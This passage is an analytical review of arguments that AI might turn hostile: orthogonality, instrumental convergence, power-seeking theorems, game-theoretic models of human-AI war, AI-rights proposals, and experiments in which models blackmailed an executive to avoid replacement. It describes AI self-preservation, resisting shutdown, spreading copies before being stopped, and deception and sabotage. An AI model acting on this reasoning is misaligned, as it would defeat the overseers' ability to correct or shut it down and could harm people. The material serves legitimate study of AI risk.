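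A machine can even have harm as its final goal without feeling hatred. Yampolskiy imagines a hacker who reverses a sign in a medical system's goal, so that the system seeks to cause cancer as an end in itself. The system need not enjoy doing so. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people readily think of words such as "fear" and "resentment" when a system plans and negotiates, and that these words make the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. Consciousness matters more for other questions, such as whether the machine deserves blame and whether switching it off would wrong it.

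### From almost any goal to conflict

Few developers would deliberately build a machine that wants to hurt people. The usual argument for expecting hostility therefore tries to show that harmless-looking goals lead to it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the central idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Set out step by step, the argument is:

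1. A machine of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal.
2. Developers cannot reliably choose a machine's final goal, so it will probably differ from what people would want.
3. For most final goals, a machine is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps its goal, becomes more intelligent, and gains better technology and more resources.
4. A capable machine will therefore pursue these things.
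5. People can switch the machine off or alter it, and they use resources that it could use.
6. The machine therefore has reason to act against people.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the third step with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Omohundro called such aims "drives", meaning tendencies, not necessarily felt urges, that a system will have unless its designers counteract them.

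### Can a very intelligent mind have any goal?

The first step is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström distinguish two versions of it. The strong version is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in every environment, and the weak version is that each such combination is possible in some environment. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, if others can partly observe a machine's goals, a clever machine might change those goals to bargain better. The weak version is enough for the argument for conflict, provided that our world is one of the environments that allow dangerous combinations.

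Müller and Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Their example is "AlphaGo+++", a greatly improved version of the program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the danger suppose it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it cannot reach the thought "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a mind could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

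One reply is that the machine could have all three and still not care, just as a burglar may understand why people value their property. Müller and Cannon answer that, according to Kant and others, truly knowing that an act is right provides a motive to do it, so anyone who relies on moral knowledge without motivation must defend the possibility of such knowledge. Bostrom denies that his thesis depends on the rival view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs alone never motivate. Another reply is that reflection needs a standard, and a machine whose only standard is winning at Go will approve of its own goal. Müller and Cannon say this reply depends on the view that no goal is really better than another, which nobody in the debate has openly defended.

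The burglar example seems to be the better reply, because it works even if some goals really are better than others. Reflection might not make a machine safe anyway. Müller and Cannon note, without advocating extinction, that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to that conclusion.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend orthogonality as a modest claim about possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was probable. Gallow similarly suggests that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have some other desire that a mind could have.

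The second step is supposed to answer this by showing how training goes wrong. Thorstad mentions a program that researchers rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, which learned to put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that such errors would grow into dangerous ones. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would technically be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about humanity losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

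Thorstad expects more capable systems to misread their instructions less often. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, a danger that Russell had described. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful one would do, since a machine that understood but didn't care could give the same answer.

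### The power-seeking theorem

Most of the mathematical work addresses the third step. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent values being there, and the agent follows whichever plan yields the most reward.

Even a machine with no fear of death can have reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know its goal, so we assign each of the four outcomes a value independently and at random. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best in only one case in four. If staying on gave the machine a thousand outcomes to choose from, shutdown would be best in about one case in a thousand.

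The theorem doesn't require random values. Any goal's values can be shuffled among the outcomes. If the four outcomes are valued at 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 possible arrangements. The 10 lands on shutdown in six of them and on another outcome in eighteen. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that care about their long-run average reward. If the agent can never leave the shutdown state but could settle in other states instead, the shuffles that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it. Their example is Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player. For most reward functions, the best plan avoids being caught immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

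Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the state, and V\*(s) is the total reward the best plan would earn from there. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and cannot change that reward, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In the small case, with values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, while the position from which the machine can pick the best of three outcomes has a power of 3/4.

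The option with more power isn't always the better choice. In a counterexample from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is best two times out of three. The same figures apply to a fork in a road where one branch leads to three towns and the other is shorter but leads to only two of them. If each town is equally likely to be the traveller's favourite, the shorter road is better two times out of three.

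The theorem covers only agents that plan perfectly in finite models, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely do. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extended the results to some agents that plan imperfectly and to agents that learn their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. For example, it may be impossible to say whether a bank or a navy would give an agent more power. The paper argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

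### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad criticizes how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, such as ten different ways of counting sheep. If the machine could still choose among three outcomes outside Dreamland, one of the ten ways of counting sheep would be best in ten cases out of thirteen. Most machines would then choose to count sheep forever, and the danger would be easy to remove. If this conclusion is absurd because the ten states are so alike, then the number of outcomes is not what matters.

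Defenders of the theorem could reply that the outcomes available to a working machine differ in ways that matter for many goals, while ways of counting sheep do not. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals machines have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Shuffling the values raises a similar problem. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles in which he would prefer crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. A machine's values also have causes, mainly its training. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that designers usually try to specify good rewards,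 though they think it may still be hard to avoid rewards that encourage harmful power-seeking. One case in four is the right estimate for somebody who knows nothing about a machine's goal, and its developers should know more than that.

### Having power and pursuing it

The fourth step infers what a machine will do from what would help it. Gallow thinks being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to accumulate resources.

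Sharadin adds, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a robot whose goal is to deliver milk, staying switched on promotes that goal if nobody else would bring the milk, but perhaps not if a faster robot is waiting to take over.

To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible ones. He proves that in a single decision between two acts with different consequences, such as shutting down and staying on, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

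This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, as the small case shows. If chance decided which of the three outcomes followed from staying on, the machine would compare shutdown with the average of the three, and shutdown would be better half the time. That falls to a quarter only because the machine can choose among the three later. Gallow's result for single decisions therefore has little bearing on instrumental convergence, which is about getting into a better position for later decisions.

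When Gallow considers sequences of decisions, he does find that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later or leave less to chance. These biases can be slight. In one example with three options, Sia is 38 per cent likely to choose the act that leaves least to chance and 29 per cent likely to choose the one that leaves most. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology, and notes that ending a disruptive machine's life might leave less to chance than protecting it.

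Gallow concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all. They give some support to the worry about shutdown, because a machine that is off has no later choices. In many realistic situations, a bias towards keeping choices open will also be a bias towards staying on.

### Would a machine protect its goal?

If a machine protects its goal from change, people cannot easily correct a mistake in that goal. The usual illustration is Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

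Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take suitable means to the ends it has, not to preserve those ends. A woman training for a marathon who drops the goal in March isn't irrational if she stays in bed in April, because by then she has no marathon to prepare for. She never fails to take the means her goal requires while she still has it. Whether she had good reasons to drop it is a question about choosing ends, which the convergence argument does not address.

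A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a post about the paper, suspects that the dispute is merely about words. The commenter says the machines to fear are those that want something incompatible with human values and want it the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder. The timing argument does seem more useful for deciding what counts as irrational than for predicting behaviour. Gandhi still opposes killing when someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill, and taking it would be a poor way to prevent deaths. A machine's goals might drift without any failure of reasoning, but that is little reason to expect the machine to welcome an engineer's attempt to change them.

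A machine can sometimes serve its present goal best by letting that goal change. Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to press the button on its left as often as possible. Pressing that button would make it want to press the one on its right, but pressing the right-hand button would change its goal back, so it would then press the left one again.

### From wanting resources to harming people

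Even a machine that pursues resources and avoids shutdown may do no serious harm. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue those things, and that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help nearly everyone, and nearly everyone tries to earn some. But Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

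The theorem doesn't establish the last claim. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best plans tend to involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance would explain why a machine with the goal of disempowering humanity was hard to stop, but not why it had that goal. Avoiding shutdown could still bring a machine into conflict with the people trying to switch it off. The *Terminator* films likewise don't explain why Skynet goes from defending itself to waging war on everyone else.

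The step from seeking resources to hostility requires several more assumptions. One is that more resources keep helping the machine achieve its goal. The milk robot has no use for more resources once it reaches your door, but a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel.

People must also be an obstacle to the machine's goal. Gallow points out that there is no general reason to think a machine can gain power only if humanity loses it. Turner and colleagues cite studies in which programs that tried to increase a human player's control over events behaved helpfully, while programs that tried to reduce it became adversaries. A machine that could mine asteroids as easily as it could seize farmland would have less reason to disturb people, unless they threatened to switch it off.

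A machine would turn hostile in pursuit of a goal only if nothing else it cared about outweighed the gain from hostility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios usually involve a machine with a single overriding goal, whereas living things balance many. It argues that having many values helps intelligence cope with an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would keep them. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems to countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

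How much weight the machine gives human survival matters, however. Suppose it values human survival as much as a trillion paperclips, which sounds like enormous concern for human life. At about a gram each, a trillion paperclips require a million tonnes of steel, which the world's steelworks now produce in about five hours. If the machine could make many more paperclips than that by killing everyone, it would do so. People would be safer if the machine treated their survival as a limit on what it may do, or if the value of extra paperclips fell so quickly that no number of them could outweigh human survival.

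Finally, the machine has to expect that attacking people will serve its goal better than the alternatives. In philosophers' descriptions, the paperclip maximiser has an endless goal, can use everything that people need, and cares about nothing but paperclips. Even so, if an engineer could easily switch it off, it would probably make more paperclips by doing its job than by attacking people.

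## When would attacking humans be a rational choice?

A machine whose goals conflict with ours might do better by making a deal than by fighting, even if it is powerful enough to fight, because war destroys things both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions rational states have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of a war must therefore include both a clash of interests and something that stops the two sides from finding such a settlement or trusting each other to keep it.

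*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that are about as powerful as people, can anticipate what others will do, and have goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein thinks the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially large.

### What each side would accept

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity.

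The AI will accept any share above p(1 − d). People will accept any deal that leaves them more than (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most they will give up is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of everything, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, and both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what war is worth to humanity, not the most that humanity would concede.)

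The gap between the two limits is always d, the amount the war would waste. The AI's odds of winning only move the range up or down. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, for instance, the AI would settle for anything above 0.08, and people would concede up to 0.28.

However, a deal has to be available. People currently own nearly everything, including the AI systems. An AI that owned nothing and had an even chance of winning a war would expect 0.4 from fighting and 0 from leaving things as they are, so attacking would be rational if nobody was willing to negotiate.

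### Disagreement about who would win

So far both sides have agreed on p. Suppose instead that the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put it at 40 per cent. With d still at 0.2, the AI wants at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and people will concede at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. They fight, although each side is acting sensibly given what it believes. If the AI's estimate is p₁ and the human estimate of the same chance is p₂, no deal exists when

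p₁ − p₂ > d/(1 − d)

If war would destroy a fifth of everything (d = 0.2), the limit is 0.25. If it would destroy half, the limit is 1, and no disagreement about the odds could rule out a deal. Optimism is therefore dangerous mainly when people expect war to destroy little.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect poor estimates. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and weapons that kill people may not affect software. Developers also have little insight into how their systems would pursue a goal.

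Goldstein acknowledges that both sides could be equally unsure and still agree. He expects them to disagree because they would analyse evidence differently, and because many people may assume that machines can only be docile. People who gave the AI no chance of winning would concede at most 0.2 to avoid the damage of a fight. An AI with a better than one-in-four chance of winning would rather fight than accept that.

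Each side also has reason to bluff about its strength. The AI could prove its strength by demonstrating what it can do, but it would lose some capabilities by revealing them. For example, if it shows that it can break into a power grid, engineers can find and fix the vulnerability it used.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. These would help with disagreement about how strong the AI is now, but they could make things worse if they revealed that it would soon be much stronger.

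### A rival that is growing stronger

A *preventive* war is one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. To see why it can be rational, suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both periods, and it destroys a fifth of the resources in each. The AI's chance of winning a war is 20 per cent in the first period and 80 per cent in the second.

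If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period, which is everything. In the second period the AI may be able to dictate terms, and it will then leave them only what a war would be worth to them by then, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In that case peace gives them at most 1.16 in total, which is less than they can expect from fighting now.

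| | Humanity | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Peace, with people taking everything now and the AI dictating terms later | 1.16 | 0.84 | 2 |

People do better by attacking, even though war wastes 0.4. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people everything now and 0.4 later, for a total of 1.4. The AI would promise this, but once it was strong enough to take 0.84, it would have no reason to keep its promise, and people can foresee that.

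The result depends on who can dictate terms in the second period. If people could, they would get 0.36 in that period, for a total of 1.36, and would keep the peace. The result also depends on how much the AI's chance of winning rises. If it rose only to 60 per cent, peace would be worth up to 1.32 to people even if the AI dictated terms. War becomes the better choice for people once the AI's expected chance of winning exceeds 65 per cent.

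Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, which some historians think was partly meant to stop Russia from overtaking Germany. He expects AI to cause larger and more sudden shifts in the balance of power than in these cases, because developers keep adding computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems. He therefore proposes limits on how fast AI abilities may grow and on the use of AI to improve AI.

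In this example, humanity has the reason to attack, not the AI. War now is worth 0.32 to the AI, while waiting has an expected value of 0.84. An AI that expects to become stronger should wait, as the AIs in AI 2027 do, unless it thinks people are about to act against it.

A single AI system may be in a different position from AI as a whole. Companies regularly replace old models, so a system could be at the height of its power just as its makers prepare to switch it off. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war now and will have none in the second period. War is worth 0.32 to it, and peace is worth nothing unless people give it something. They could avoid the war by handing over slightly more than 0.32 before the shutdown. This deal is easier to make than one with a rising power because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise later. At present, however, the system couldn't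 legally own what it was given.

Some deals would shift the balance of power. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, give whoever holds them a military advantage, so whichever side concedes them becomes weaker. Goldstein thinks an off-switch would pose a similar problem. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker too. Even a partial concession shifts the balance somewhat.

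### The advantage of striking first

A side makes a *pre-emptive* attack because it believes the other is about to attack. This makes sense only if moving first helps. Suppose moving first raises the attacker's chance of winning by f. The AI then wants at least (p + f)(1 − d), and people want at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d).

If the odds are even and d is 0.2, a first-strike advantage of 10 percentage points shrinks the range of acceptable deals from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. If the advantage is above 12.5 points, no acceptable deal is left. A narrow range is dangerous because a small disagreement about the odds can lead to war. With the 10-point advantage, the two sides would fight if they disagreed by more than 5 points, compared with 25 points without it. According to the course notes *Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, Fearon thought that first-strike advantages mattered because they narrowed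 the range, and that preventive war was the more common and important problem.

Both sides could gain a large advantage by striking first. People could easily stop an AI that was still confined to one company's computers, but might never find all the copies once it had spread. So the AI would want to spread before anyone tried to stop it, and the company would want to act before that happened. Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power share the same basic mechanism. In each, a side that holds back now cannot rely on the other to make its restraint worthwhile.

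### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause is what he calls missing focal points, and it has more to do with how a war escalates than with how it starts. He models the choice between limited and total war as a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humanity: total war | Humanity: limited war |
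|---|---|---|
| **AI: total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI: limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint. But a side that expects the other to wage total war should do the same, since its payoff is then 0.1 instead of 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too.

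Enemies who can't negotiate can still settle on the same limits if some limits stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called these *focal points*. If several people try to pick the same positive whole number without talking, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as focal points. Schelling observed that such limits usually have to apply to both sides. Each side has a reason to spare the other's cities, for example, because its own cities could be attacked too.

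An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory. It could have nothing to fear from germs, so it would gain nothing from a mutual ban on biological weapons. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, so people would struggle to attack them without killing other humans. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike by separating civilian from military AIs, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish lists of the retaliation each act of war would bring. For example, people might list which computing cluster they would destroy for each city they lost.

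The effect of a lack of limits on the outbreak of war is less clear than Goldstein's list of causes implies. If both sides know that any war will be total, they expect more destruction, and a larger d makes more deals acceptable. Fear of total war is the usual explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The lack of limits would make a war between people and AI worse, but it might make one less likely.

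### A prisoner's dilemma created by the law

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what would happen under today's law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the police and courts will support the company's right to do so. The company benefits from the replacement, but an AI that resists may attack anyone likely to side with the company, which could be all of humanity.

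In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff again comes first:

| | Humanity: attack | Humanity: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI: ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

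This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

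Fearon's states would compromise, but the players in this game can't. The payoffs also give an extreme advantage to striking first. A side that attacks alone loses nothing to the other and ends up with five-sixths of what the two sides together would have had under peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games, including a stag hunt, might describe the situation equally well. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but it doesn't show that conflict is the default.

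The threat of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off, because it has nothing to lose by breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for something to offer it.

A legal right not to be deleted is the obvious candidate for preventing conflict. They suppose that penalties for mistreating AIs raise the payoff of an AI that obeys exploitative owners from 0 to 1,500, and lower the owners' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000. Owners still prefer exploiting the AI, since leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. This peace has an odd flaw, because if people became kinder and left the AI alone, its best response would be to attack them.

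The peace is also fragile. If attacking alone were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no penalty could produce peace. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, which together exceed the 3,999 available to share. An AI might not trust people's promise anyway, because they would lose money every day they kept it.

### Trade as a way out

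Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it, as companies already can. These rights would not make a peace treaty between humans and AIs enforceable, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. But a court could enforce small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked.

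Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but a side can attack only once and can trade indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so peace is more profitable than attacking. Unlike the right not to be deleted, trade also makes neither side worse off.

The model leaves out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight, for instance because the relationship might end. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only mean more trades were necessary. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. With these numbers, trade can be worth more than attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. Larger trades would raise this limit, and the payoffs are only illustrative, but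 a high enough discount could mean that no number of trades would be worth more than attacking.

They point out that the result requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have reason to attack at that point, and then to attack slightly earlier to avoid being attacked first. A date by which everyone expected the AI to be far stronger could have much the same effect.

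Trade doesn't remove the bad outcome either. If one side expects an attack, attacking is still its best response, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein argue that the large gains from trade make cooperation the natural choice. How large they have to be depends on how much each side trusts the other:

| Total value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will not attack |
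|---|---|
| 5,001 (1,667 trades) | 99.9% |
| 6,000 (2,000 trades) | 50% |
| 14,000 (about 4,667 trades) | 10% |

Peace therefore becomes possible at the 1,667th trade, but for it to be likely between parties who distrust each other, trade has to be worth much more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while people could still exploit AIs safely, because giving up that profit would show that people meant to cooperate. The law would be what Schelling called a focal point, a choice each side expects the other to make.

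Some historical evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Religious violence is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In one experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries also associate it with peace, although Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

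People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its chips for mathematics.

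This works only if people don't use up the resource the AI is shortest of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the bottleneck, the AI would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve.

### Would a far stronger AI need to bargain?

Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humanity, comparing them to people stepping on ant-hills. The formula shows why, since an AI that is certain to win a war that would destroy 1 per cent of resources will accept no less than 99 per cent of them. If it can win without destroying any resources, people have nothing to bargain with. Whether it would then leave people alone depends on what else it values.

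Salib and Goldstein reply that few AIs would be that strong. An AI could ignore the losses from a war only if it could win quickly and almost without risk, before people could destroy things it wanted. People could deliberately increase what an AI would lose, for example by building a system that would automatically wreck the world's production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Ordinary life could continue without those chips, so losing them would harm the AI more than it would harm people.

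In the bargaining model, this raises d. If such a system would destroy 30 per cent of what the AI wanted, even an AI sure of victory would do better to leave people with up to 30 per cent than to attack. But the system would have to survive an attack by an opponent that could study it beforehand, and a false alarm would do enormous damage. The AI would also have a reason to disable the system before anyone finished it.

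The reply is more convincing about the period when AI and people are roughly equal than about how long that period would last. If it lasted only a few months, people would have little time to pass laws, build trade or learn to trust the AI systems. Goldstein's own argument about sudden power shifts makes a short period more plausible.

### Would AI act as one side?

The models treat AI as a single party, but AI systems might have different goals and different owners. Goldstein replies that a war doesn't require an AI government. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised AIs could fight as guerrillas. They could also organise gradually, starting with strikes and shared research, then mutual protection and eventually taxes. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies of one system, with identical goals and the ability to coordinate, are best treated as a single actor.

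If AIs differ from one another, people can take advantage of it. Schelling pointed out that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't agree on who goes first. Goldstein therefore suggests building AIs with varied designs and giving them ties to particular countries so that they don't identify with one another. An AI planning an attack would then have to consider that other AIs might report it or fight on the human side. The drawback is that a peace agreement with one AI would not bind the others.

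Humanity isn't a single party either, and this seems the more serious problem for the models. A company may provoke a conflict that mostly harms other people. Politicians might blame AIs for unemployment and start a fight to distract voters, as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did over the Falklands in 1982. An AI that could trust most people would still have to worry about the few who controlled its power supply.

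### What if the AI's values rule out an attack?

Both papers assume that an AI's goals conflict with ours and that it will attack if attacking best serves its goals. An AI might also care somewhat about people, and the model can include this as an extra loss from war. If the harm to people in a war is as bad for the AI as losing 0.1 of the resources, then with even odds and d at 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to it instead of 0.4, so it will settle for less. If the harm were as bad for it as losing more than 0.4 of the resources, it would not fight even if people offered it nothing. An AI with an absolute rule against killing would never make this calculation.

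Hatred has the opposite effect. If the AI values killing people more than the resources the war would destroy, there is no deal that both sides would prefer to war. The warehouse system whose final goal is human suffering might accept a truce while it was weak, but no division of resources would satisfy it permanently.

Even an AI with good values could end up in conflict with humans, because people might not be able to tell that its values were good. A hostile AI that was waiting for its chance could behave exactly like a harmless one for years. People who feared a hostile AI might therefore attack a harmless one, which would then have to choose between accepting its destruction and fighting back.

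### Could rights make the power shift faster?

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that this might make an AI unbeatable when people would otherwise have had some chance of defeating it. They argue that the risk is worth taking because AIs and humans would fight anyway if AIs had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the war. If an AI is already unbeatable, they expect people to die whether or not it has rights.

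Their proposal would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets from regulators. An AI that broke the rules could lose its money or its licence to trade, which would be a punishment only because it would now have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein want penalties to depend on how far a violation moved the AI towards becoming uncontrollable, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

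The argument that rights can only delay a war depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model. If people could have kept control of the AI for another ten years and used the time to make it safer, giving it property might cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. In the two-period example, people keep the peace if they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 60 per cent, but attack if they expect it to rise to 80 per cent. Rights that raised the expected figure from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore give people a reason to attack.

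Trade could offset this by making the future richer. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent, people can expect only 16 per cent of the second period's resources. Peace would be worth more to them than the 1.28 they would get from war only if trade increased those resources by more than 75 per cent.

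## Do existing AI systems show goal-directed hostility?

In experiments, AI models have blackmailed, deceived and sabotaged the people they worked for. In July 2026, one also tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. The models mostly caused harm to finish a task or protect something they favoured, or as a side effect they disregarded. None of these cases shows a model hurting people as an end in itself. It is harder to establish whether the models had lasting goals, because researchers have to infer goals from behaviour in mostly invented situations and from the models' own accounts of what they were doing.

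### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a series of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model manages email for an invented company and has the goal of advancing American industry. The emails show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

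The models used blackmail as a means of getting the executive to cancel the replacement. No model blackmailed anyone when the company shared its goal and nobody planned to replace it. It is less clear why the models tried to prevent the replacement. Some used blackmail even when the new system would pursue the same goal, so the usual argument that a machine protects itself to finish its task doesn't explain those runs.

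*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of the article, including Anthropic's claim that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The evidence for this is largely the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. So the blackmail probably wasn't just a response to an obvious test. But the researchers built the scenario to leave few other options, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

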